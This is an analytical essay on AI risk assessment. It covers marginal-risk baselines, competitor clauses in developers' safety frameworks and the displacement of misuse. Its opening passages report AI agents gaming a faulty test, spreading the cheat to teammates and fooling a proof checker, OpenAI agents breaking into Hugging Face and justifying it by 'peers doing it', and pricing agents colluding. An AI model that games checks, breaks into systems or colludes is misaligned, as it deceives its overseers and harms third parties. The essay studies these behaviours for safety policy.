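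A tester could show one agent a made-up record containing a cheat, as Vaid did in many of the experiments, but this already tests interaction, because the record stands in for a teammate's actions. It also can't show how far cheating will spread, which depends on who sees whose work. To study that, Vaid built 12 networks in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. One agent in each network had orders to cheat in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. On one programming problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the remaining 191 rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. In a separate experiment with teams of the same size and an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, two or three of the 191 agents would have cheated, but nearly 60 did.

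The difference between 44% and 2% in the networks probably overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbor, because neighbors share other influences. For instance, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, with no cheat in view. The experiments that varied only the contents of the record are better evidence of cause and effect. Contagion also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents in networks working on a second problem cheated.

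Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Other agents can still see code that passes the faulty test even after the cheat is rejected. Timing also mattered for warnings. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

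Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one model in 14 of the 17, and studied only programming problems with a faulty test, so the experiments don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which an agent working on mathematical proofs found its own way to fool the checker. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

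Something similar seems to have happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Anderson, the agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it". But agents that found the board were probably already misbehaving, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

Agents can cause problems by interacting even when none of them cheats. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. Each tried to get its own jobs accepted by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance at most, but in one run the agents together made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

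### From interacting systems to people who respond

Vaid's agents influenced one another, which statisticians call interference, but people didn't change their behavior in response. Developers didn't retrain the agents, users didn't lose trust in them, and companies didn't rewrite their rules. In the formulas for the two effects, b0 stands for what people do, and it stays the same whether a tester examines one agent or 256. Testing the whole product, or many products together, improves the estimate of H(1, b0), the harm after release if everyone else behaves as before. General equilibrium reasoning replaces b0 with b(1), what people do after the model is released.

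Suppose the developer in the fraud example tests its product with account monitoring switched on and finds that fraudsters succeed 8% of the time instead of 10%. It then runs the fraudsters' AI agents against the banks' existing screening agents, and the success rate falls to 6%. Both tests make the assessment more realistic, but they don't show whether the number of attackers will grow from 1,000 to 1,100 or whether the banks will buy better filters.

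The distinction is easy to miss because critics of isolated testing often make several of these points together. The email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor mention already exist, so taking them into account only describes the present more accurately. But they also note that people will have to judge pictures and videos differently once a realistic image no longer proves that something happened, which is a change in behavior caused by the technology. Kempermann and colleagues cite a common division of AI evaluation into capabilities, human interaction and systemic impacts. It doesn't make the same distinction, since a systemic impact may come from machines affecting one another or from people adapting.

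Markets run by AI agents are a harder case. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices as competing sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Economists would call this strategic behavior, and it could settle into an equilibrium in the strict sense. For a release decision, though, the agents are part of the product, and the developer can observe their collusion before launch. What happens after launch depends on how people respond. Shoppers may go elsewhere, new sellers may undercut the agents, and regulators may ban them.

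A developer with enough money can build a product or a network of AI agents and test it before release, though it needs rivals' cooperation if their agents are involved. It can't test how criminals, banks and competitors will act next year, because many of them will decide what to do only after they see the model. To predict their decisions, an assessor needs evidence about people that a larger simulation of AI agents can't supply, such as how attackers and defenders responded to earlier releases.

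## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Assessors can account for part of the outside world without predicting anyone's decisions by comparing the new model with the tools people already have. This comparison measures the model's marginal risk rather than the absolute risk, which includes the risk that would exist without the model.

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), explains that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. A comparison can be useful even when the probabilities with and without the model are both uncertain. For example, a tester may not know how often weapons projects succeed but can still observe that volunteers complete a laboratory task more often with one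 model than with another. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how many mistakes the existing process makes, because the outcomes take years to appear or cost too much to check, so *MARIA* assesses the new system by how it differs from the old one.

### The six-step framework

Much of the current use of marginal risk in AI goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who were writing about open-weight models. Researchers had shown, for example, that such models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing pandemics. But the same information was on the internet, so people who agreed about the test result could disagree about whether it mattered. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps, adapted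 from computer security, for analyzing one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. A lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defenses.
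5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defenses that use the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

In two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers looking for software flaws already had good tools, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models. Photoshop had long made fake sexual images possible, but users could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a phone. There were already victims, and nobody could withdraw the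 models.

In the sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues spelled out the assumptions behind the conclusion about software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Those assumptions need rechecking now that OpenAI has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

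Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published analyses of misuse against their six steps. Six were incomplete, and four contained no evidence on marginal risk. These analyses could not show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the danger, though this didn't make them wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

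Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the six steps to settle whether to release a model. They point out that the steps don't include comparing the benefits of a release with its risks, or accounting for what people lose if the developer withholds the model. The steps also cover only known dangers.

### Four baselines and four answers

The fourth step does not specify a baseline. An analyst can compare a release with the present situation or with a hypothetical one, such as a release of the same model under tighter control, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In the fraud example, 400 of 1,000 attackers use the new model and there are 70 successful frauds a month. The table compares that total with four possible baselines, again with invented numbers.

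| Baseline | Frauds in the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: attackers succeed 5% of the time | 50 | +20 |
| A past date: 100 attackers had a weak model and succeeded 6% of the time | 51 | +19 |
| The developer's previous model: 400 attackers used it and succeeded 8% of the time | 62 | +8 |
| A competitor's model: 300 attackers used one as good as the new model | 65 | +5 |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines for marginal risk into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind they refer to.

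Even pre-AI baselines differ. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one threshold for biological and chemical weapons is meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons by the experts a team would have to recruit without the model, for example if it had only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore count as a larger advance over OpenAI's baseline than over Anthropic's.

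Comparing a model with its predecessor is practical because testers can run the same tests on both. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. They also list human performance as a baseline, which Anthropic used when it compared its model's score on a virology quiz with the experts' average. That comparison describes the model's ability, but a model can outperform experts and still add little risk if another model already outperforms them.

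The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding on one release needs a post-AI baseline, which comes closer to H(0, b(0)), the harm there would be without the release. A government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous needs a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline would already include all the danger from earlier models, so the government's estimate of the risk from AI would leave that danger out.

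Even the best baseline is only part of a general equilibrium assessment, because it includes the substitutes people already have but usually leaves out how they will respond to the deployment. In the fraud example, it leaves out the new attackers and the banks' better filters. Kapoor and colleagues go further than most by including the defenders' reaction in their fifth step, but they have no step for people who take up fraud because it has become easier, or for a rival who launches early.

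The comparison also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. If such a model remains open to jailbreaks, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and users can weaken its protections further by training it themselves. A comparison on the day of release would not include these later changes. For open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, the framework therefore recommends continuous monitoring after release, as well as outside audits and the most intensive testing beforehand.

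### When a competitor's model lowers the bar

Some developers use the competitor baseline to decide how much protection their models need. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks as of October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A developer using this baseline might weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

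In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured risk against a baseline without other advanced AI systems, and it allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. It broadened the exception in October 2024. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

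OpenAI added a similar clause, with more conditions, to version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before adjusting its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that another developer had released such a model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

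The condition about staying more protective limits how far standards can fall. Developers who follow it can't undercut one another, because nobody who uses the clause can end up with the weakest safeguards. But the weakest developer still determines how low the others may go. If OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could rule that out, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

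In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version still allowed weaker protection against theft of a model if the model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker protection.

Meta's framework of February 2025 instead made the comparison part of the threshold itself. A model reaches Meta's critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, two equally capable models released on the same day would both fall short of the critical level, because either one could enable the scenario without the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer, comparing their models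 with tools already available, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models among those tools.

Anthropic's policy no longer contains this clause. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own, so it has less need for an exception that would let it lower its standards.

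In return, Anthropic has accepted new duties to explain itself. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must analyze the absolute risk each threat still poses after safeguards. It has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is small. If it considers the risk from the industry's AI systems high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These rules make a decision to proceed easier to criticize,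 but they are a weaker commitment than the original one to pause.

The current policy also includes comparisons that can make Anthropic more careful. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to show that it can contain catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can show this for their own models, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

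"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a November filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build. The day before, the company had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The filing alone does not commit Anthropic to a delay, because its commitments to delay also require strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether those commitments apply.

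OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* and has added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the newer framework, it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI uses two baselines. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model is dangerous, and under the April 2025 clause it may consider competitors' models when deciding which safeguards to require.

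European rules leave some room for this kind of reasoning. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI covers safety measures in Commitment 5 and security measures in Commitment 6. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 as allowing developers to compare their models with open-weight models for security risks. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. It is less clear whether developers may make such comparisons for safety risks.

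### Three things a developer would have to verify

Before weakening its safeguards on these grounds, a developer would have to show that the competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very hard to show and note that the frameworks do not describe how the companies would do so.

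It is hard to tell whether a competitor's model has passed the threshold. Developers have trouble judging this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Outsiders with good access have trouble too. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer assessing a competitor's model would usually have to rely on published test results and press releases, which may be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Developers have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps but requires the other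 company's cooperation.

A developer should also treat uncertainty about a competitor's model differently from uncertainty about its own. OpenAI has sometimes treated its own models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, which led to stronger protection. Making the same assumption about a competitor's model could lead to weaker protection, because OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a competitor's model is dangerous. The requirement to "rigorously confirm" the situation guards against this if OpenAI applies it strictly.

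Outsiders can't easily tell whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker, because companies keep some of them secret, either for commercial reasons or to stop attackers from studying them. An outsider who sends test requests can see which ones the model refuses, but not whether the company flags the account and closes it a week later. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. Commercial pressure could also encourage a company to overrate its own protections and underrate its competitors'.

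To judge whether weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same, the developer first has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk (OpenAI's word) or a "small" one (Anthropic's), then work out which safeguards it could relax and by how much. The answer depends on the type of harm. For misuse, total risk would stay about the same only under certain conditions, chiefly that attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

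For accidents, the argument usually fails because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose one company's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. A second company's chatbot has 20 million users and better safeguards, and it harms 1 in a million, or 20 people. If the second company relaxes its safeguards to match the first's, its chatbot will harm 200 people a year, and the total will rise from 120 to 300. The additional 180 people are harmed even though an equally unsafe chatbot was already available. The argument is stronger for misuse, because a criminal who wants to make a weapon needs only one model that will help.

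This objection has limited force against the clauses as written. OpenAI's covers only certain categories of severe harm, and Anthropic's policy only catastrophic risks, so ordinary bad advice falls outside both. But both companies treat loss of control over an AI system as a severe risk, and that risk can also grow with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also share code and strategies, which would further increase the combined danger.

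### How small increases accumulate

Suppose all these judgments are correct and each new release raises total risk by only 2%. After 20 releases, total risk is 49% higher than at the start (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). After 35 releases, it has doubled. Thirteen developers each releasing three models a year would reach that point in less than a year.

If developers compare each model with those already on the market, every one of the 35 assessments will show an increase of 2%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which nobody notices a danger because it grows so gradually. If developers instead measured risk against its level at a fixed date, the 20th assessment would show the full 49% increase. But a fixed baseline would not determine whose release to stop, since each developer could still correctly say that it had added only 2%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines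 in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, as well as state which baseline they use.

The calculation assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If better defenses cut the risk by 2% after each release, it would stay almost level. But an assessor can't assume that defenses will improve this much, and a comparison with the latest competing model would not show whether they had.

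Marginal risk can also make a dangerous model look acceptable because other models are dangerous. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. With no other source of danger, releasing it adds 50 percentage points to the risk. If competitors' models already carry a 90% chance of catastrophe, and the dangers are independent, releasing it raises the total to 95%, adding only 5 points even though the model is just as dangerous.

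### The developers' reply, and a rule from transport

Developers reply that a safeguard nobody else adopts provides little safety. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described protections whose "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". OpenAI says that a competitor without comparable safeguards limits how far OpenAI can reduce risk with its own. If attackers can choose among five equally capable models and four have no protections, guarding the fifth may prevent very little misuse. The careful developer may also lose time, money and customers. Williams and colleagues accept that the basic reasoning is intuitive, but they note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Similar reasoning occasionally appears in biological research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already study may add little risk, but those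 laboratories are strictly regulated.

The reply is strongest when the competitor's safeguards are fixed, as with an open-weight model that nobody can recall. It is weaker when competitors are still choosing their safeguards, because one developer's safeguards then form part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five developers have similar clauses, and one calculates that weakening its own safeguards would add 2 units of risk. If the other four then weaken theirs for the same reason and each adds 2 units, the total increase is 10. The first developer's estimate was accurate with the others' behavior held fixed, but its decision changed their behavior.

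European transport regulators use existing systems as a baseline in a way that prevents this. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for later systems. A railway company can't justify a less safe train by pointing to a worse one elsewhere. Williams and colleagues make the same point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting one company relax its safety measures because a competitor had more deaths. A competitor clause, however, lets one developer's weak safeguards lower the standard for others.

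Developers could adopt such a rule for AI by requiring each model to be at least as safe as the best comparable one. This would stop safeguards from getting weaker, but it would not necessarily limit total harm. Unlike a new train, which often replaces an old one, a new AI model usually joins others that people go on using. Twenty models, each as safe as the one before, could cause more accidents than a single model if they brought in many more users.

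## Whether blocked misuse moves to other tools

A developer that lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level assumes that anyone those safeguards had blocked would have used the competitor's model instead. Misuse that moves to another tool, target or method when the first is blocked is called displacement. Some blocked misusers give up, and others settle for something worse. If they all found equally good substitutes, safeguards on a single model would prevent nothing.

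### A formula for displacement

Suppose a safeguard stops N people from misusing a model, and each of them would have caused an amount of harm h. A share s of them switch to a substitute that is q times as effective, so each switcher causes q × h. The rest cause no harm. Total harm is N × h without the safeguard and N × s × q × h with it, so the share of harm that the safeguard avoids is

1 − s·q

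If 60% of the blocked misusers switch (s = 0.6) and the substitute is half as effective (q = 0.5), the safeguard prevents 70% of the harm. If all of them switched to the same substitute, it would still prevent half. The benefit disappears only when s·q reaches 1. Above 1, the safeguard increases harm, which can happen if the substitute is more dangerous than the original.

The substitute can also be a method that doesn't use AI. In the fraud example, 400 attackers use the new model and commit 40 frauds a month. If the developer blocked them all, 300 would use an equally good rival model (q = 1) and 100 would go back to working without AI, with half the success rate (q = 0.5). Because all 400 switch and the average q is 0.875, the safeguard prevents 12.5% of the 40 frauds, or 5 a month. This equals the model's marginal risk against a competitor baseline, because both calculations compare the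 model with what its users would use without it.

Averages can overstate how much harm a safeguard prevents if the most harmful misusers also find it easiest to switch. Suppose the safeguard blocks 90 amateurs, who would each cause 1 unit of harm, and 10 experts, who would each cause 10 units, for a total of 190. All the experts switch to a substitute that is 90% as effective for them, and a third of the amateurs switch to one that is half as effective. If everyone is weighted equally, the share who switch is s = 0.4 and the average effectiveness of their substitutes is q = 0.6, so the safeguard seems to prevent 76% of the harm. But the experts still cause 90 units and the amateurs 15, so it prevents 85 of the 190 units, or 45%.

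Protection can also spread beyond its target. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd named this "diffusion of benefits" in 1994. A burglar who notices new cameras on one street may stay away from the next street too. If a developer closes some fraudsters' accounts and reports them to the police, other fraudsters may hear about it and stop using any company's model. Let d be the harm prevented among people the safeguard did not block, as a share of the harm those it did block would have caused. The total harm avoided, as a share of that same harm, is then 1 − s·q + d. If d is 0.1, the 70% in the first example becomes 80%.

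### The three conditions for misuse to stay the same

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for total misuse to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. They assume the two models are equally capable and do not present the list as complete.

Misusers can switch to the competitor's less protected model only if they know about it. Williams and colleagues question whether they would, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. If a famous model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist might not realize that an obscure one would. If the famous model's developer then relaxes its safeguards, the terrorist gets help that the obscure model already offered.

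Switching also has to be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but they rate this condition as questionable too. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take computing power and technical skill, and a misuser may already have built tools around their current model.

Finally, misusers must gain nothing from having both models. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, since two models can have different strengths even if they are equally capable overall. They cite work by Jones and colleagues on combining models that are individually safe.

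In the formula, equal capability means q = 1, and the first two conditions make s = 1, so safeguards on the careful developer's model prevent no harm. If one misuser in five has never heard of the weaker model, s is 0.8 and the safeguards still prevent 20% of the harm. If everyone has switched, but a person with access to both models can do 30% more damage than with either alone, lowering the safeguards would raise total harm by 30%, even though they prevent none according to the formula.

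These conditions are easier to meet for some misusers than for others. A professional hacking group can try several models and run an open-weight one on rented computers. Someone acting alone on a grievance may know only the chatbot already on their phone. A developer therefore has to judge each kind of misuse separately.

### OxyContin and heroin

The most thoroughly studied case of displacement from one tool to another involves OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill released a large dose over 12 hours, but people who crushed it could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue began shipping only a new version that was hard to crush or dissolve. The change resembles a safeguard on an AI model, because the pills still worked for patients but became harder to misuse.

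Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, while heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Many other drug policies were changing at the time, so the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. To test the link, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states, since the reformulation should have had the largest effect where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had similar heroin death rates, which followed the same trend. Afterwards, the rates rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation may explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. They found no net change in total overdose deaths, although their estimates for opioids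 other than heroin are imprecise.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar conclusion using monthly data. They used a statistical test to find the month in which the trend in heroin deaths changed, and it was the month right after the new pills arrived. None of the seven other opioids that US drug authorities track showed a similar drop in use at that time, which makes a general crackdown an unlikely explanation. Heroin deaths rose most in states where heroin was already easier to get and oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, was more widely used. They estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pills prevented, which means s·q was close to 1.

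That product doesn't measure how many people switched. It would be 1 if everyone moved to an equally deadly drug, or if half moved to one twice as deadly. Alpert and colleagues could not distinguish these cases using deaths alone, but they found that heroin treatment admissions rose much more than deaths, which suggests that many people switched. They also cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had chosen heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

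Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017. They found that the reformulation led to an additional 4.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people that year in a state where misuse had been one standard deviation higher before the change. There was some hope of later benefits because, as Alpert noted in an American Economic Association summary of the research, the new pills might keep people from starting to misuse opioids. But first-time admissions for opioid treatment did not fall.

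Powell and Pacula argue that the new demand made the illegal market grow and change. Dealers began mixing heroin with fentanyl, a cheaper and much stronger opioid, and fentanyl also turned up in cocaine. Some of the additional deaths may therefore have been among people who had never misused OxyContin. The formula with a fixed s and q leaves out such changes in supply. In AI, the equivalent would be if stricter mainstream models made the market for models without safeguards grow, and that market then served people who would not otherwise have looked for them.

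The opioid studies are strong evidence that displacement can cancel the benefit of a safeguard, but they concern an extreme case. Addiction gives people a powerful reason to keep looking for a substitute, and heroin was cheap, easy to find in many places and more lethal than the pills. By contrast, someone who can't use the best AI model to plan a cyberattack usually has to settle for a weaker one.

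### When crime moves and when it doesn't

Research on crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting. Of 574 checks for side effects, 26% found displacement, where crime shifts to other places, times, targets or methods, and 27% found diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the intervention's target. When crime did shift, the resulting increase was on average smaller than the reduction the intervention achieved.

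The 26% counts how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved, so it is not an estimate of s. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the figures as a general guide, since the reviewers only recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. In a later review, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) concluded that displacement is far from inevitable and that diffusion is more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, another later review, covers 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and also found that displacement was not common.

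A much larger experiment casts some doubt on this consensus. In 2016, the city of Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 stretches of street to receive more police patrols, better city services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. For eight months, police increased their time on 756 of them from 92 to 169 minutes a day. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, tracked reported crime on those streets and on tens of thousands of others nearby.

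They estimate that the two programs prevented about 100 crimes on the streets that received them, while crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the figures would mean that about 900 additional crimes occurred elsewhere, nine for each one prevented. Criminals moving a few streets away would not easily explain an increase that large. The more reliable finding is that the programs did not reduce total crime by more than 2–3%.

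Earlier studies could easily have missed an effect like this. The typical study had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each group, and some measured displacement only within a block or two. In Bogotá, the increase on any one nearby street was tiny, but across so many streets the total could outweigh the benefit. The same could happen with AI if a safeguard on one popular model sends a few extra misusers to each of many smaller services, none of which would see much change.

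The effects also differed by type of crime. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by 177. Each estimate is uncertain, but the difference between them is statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money will look for another street, whereas someone about to start a fight may calm down if a police officer is present. They point to similar results for other crimes with a lasting motive. In Mexico, drug traffickers moved to neighboring areas when enforcement increased, and in India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid checkpoints.

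If this pattern holds for AI, s should be high for organized fraud and low for impulsive misuse. A teenager who is angry with a classmate and asks a chatbot for a fake nude picture might drop the idea after a refusal, while a gang that lives off fraud will try another model.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. The ban was a rare natural experiment with an AI product. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied its effects on programmers and on the use of tools for getting around the block.

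Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It attracted attention for reporting that Italian programmers' output fell by half. That figure refers to how likely users who listed a company or other organization were to publish a finished version of their software, and the drop lasted two business days. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

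*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the earlier paper, no longer found this result. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and found that the ban had no significant overall effect on output, though programmers resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, found an 8.7% drop in productivity immediately afterwards. The evidence that losing ChatGPT hurt Italian programmers is therefore mixed.

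The evidence that people tried to get around the ban is more consistent. Both papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky compare Italy with an estimate, built from other EU countries, of what would have happened without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italy's score on a Google index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52.2 points higher than that estimate. Tor is a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The number of people connecting to it through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while the number using its ordinary entry points barely changed.

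Searches for VPNs fell back over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky read this as a sign that people had found a way around the block and no longer needed to search, but searches would also have fallen if people had lost interest. The figures cover everyone in Italy, so they don't show how many programmers used a VPN.

When people successfully work around a ban, its measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing access. Suppose 30% of the programmers in *Beyond Code* kept using ChatGPT through a VPN and were as productive as before. The measured drop of 8.7% would come entirely from the other 70%, whose productivity would have fallen by about 12.4% (8.7 / 0.7).

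Programmers could also use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, which remained available without a workaround. For many of them, q may have been close to 1. That could explain why overall output hardly changed, but another possible explanation is that ChatGPT was not yet helping them much.

The ban differs from a safeguard because it blocked access by location, so a VPN gave people the same product as before. A VPN won't make a model answer a request that it refuses everywhere. The closest equivalent for a safeguard is a jailbreak, which also leaves the user with the original tool. The Italian users were mostly law-abiding, so their behavior is a poor guide to how many criminals would switch. It does show that ordinary people start looking for a way around a block within days. Programmers soon posted instructions online, and this kind of publicity makes the condition about awareness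 easier to meet over time.

### How good the substitutes are now

The best AI tool left to someone blocked by every major developer's safeguards is usually an open-weight model. Rescorla (2026) reports in a July draft of *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, have historically trailed the leading closed models by around six months to a year. The recent models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were already competitive on some tasks.

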